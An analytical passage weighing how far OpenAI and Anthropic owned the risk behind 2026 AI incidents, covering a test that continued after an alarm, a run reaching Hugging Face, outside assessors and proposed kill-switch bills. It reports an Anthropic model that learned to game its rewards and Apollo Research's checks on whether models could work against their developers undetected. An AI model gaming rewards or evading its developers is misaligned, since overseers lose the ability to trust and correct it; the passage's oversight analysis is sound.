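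A critic can argue that the laboratories assigned responsibility for the risk only after harm had occurred. OpenAI had its frameworks, board committee and monitoring in place in June, yet a test continued after an alarm. The companies harmed had not agreed to bear the risk. Neither laboratory had measured that risk, and both had wrongly treated a single barrier as a limit on it. OpenAI began to decide who could stop a dangerous run only after one had reached Hugging Face.

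Defenders can reply that owning a risk means explaining what happened, repairing it and accepting the burden of doing better, not preventing every accident. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents, published them, and then replaced its first explanation with a less flattering one. It had also taken some precautions before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training after finding that a model had learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

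The two arguments mostly concern different premises. The incidents count heavily against premises 2 and 3, because the caps failed and nobody had put a bound on the probability. They give some support to premises 4 and 5, since both companies answered for the harm and spent money to reduce it. Anthropic's conduct is the better support, because no outsider seems to have forced it to search, and without searching it would have had nothing to disclose. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

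Several facts would help to decide how much the new governance limits risk:

- How many models and training runs have the safety reviews examined, and how many have they refused? One shelved release means little without the total.
- How long do staff take to stop a run in an unannounced drill? OpenAI could plant false emergencies and publish the times.
- Do incidents per million test runs fall when somebody outside the company counts them?
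- Do the pauses survive competition? OpenAI says that its pause put it at a disadvantage, and that it cannot tell whether rivals apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Outsiders now have somewhat more access to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months checking whether models could work against their developers undetected. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

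Even an assessor with good access can only report what it finds, while a regulator could order a company to stop. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. The AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by agents are still proposals. For now, each of the two laboratories decides for itself whether to stop a dangerous run it has started.
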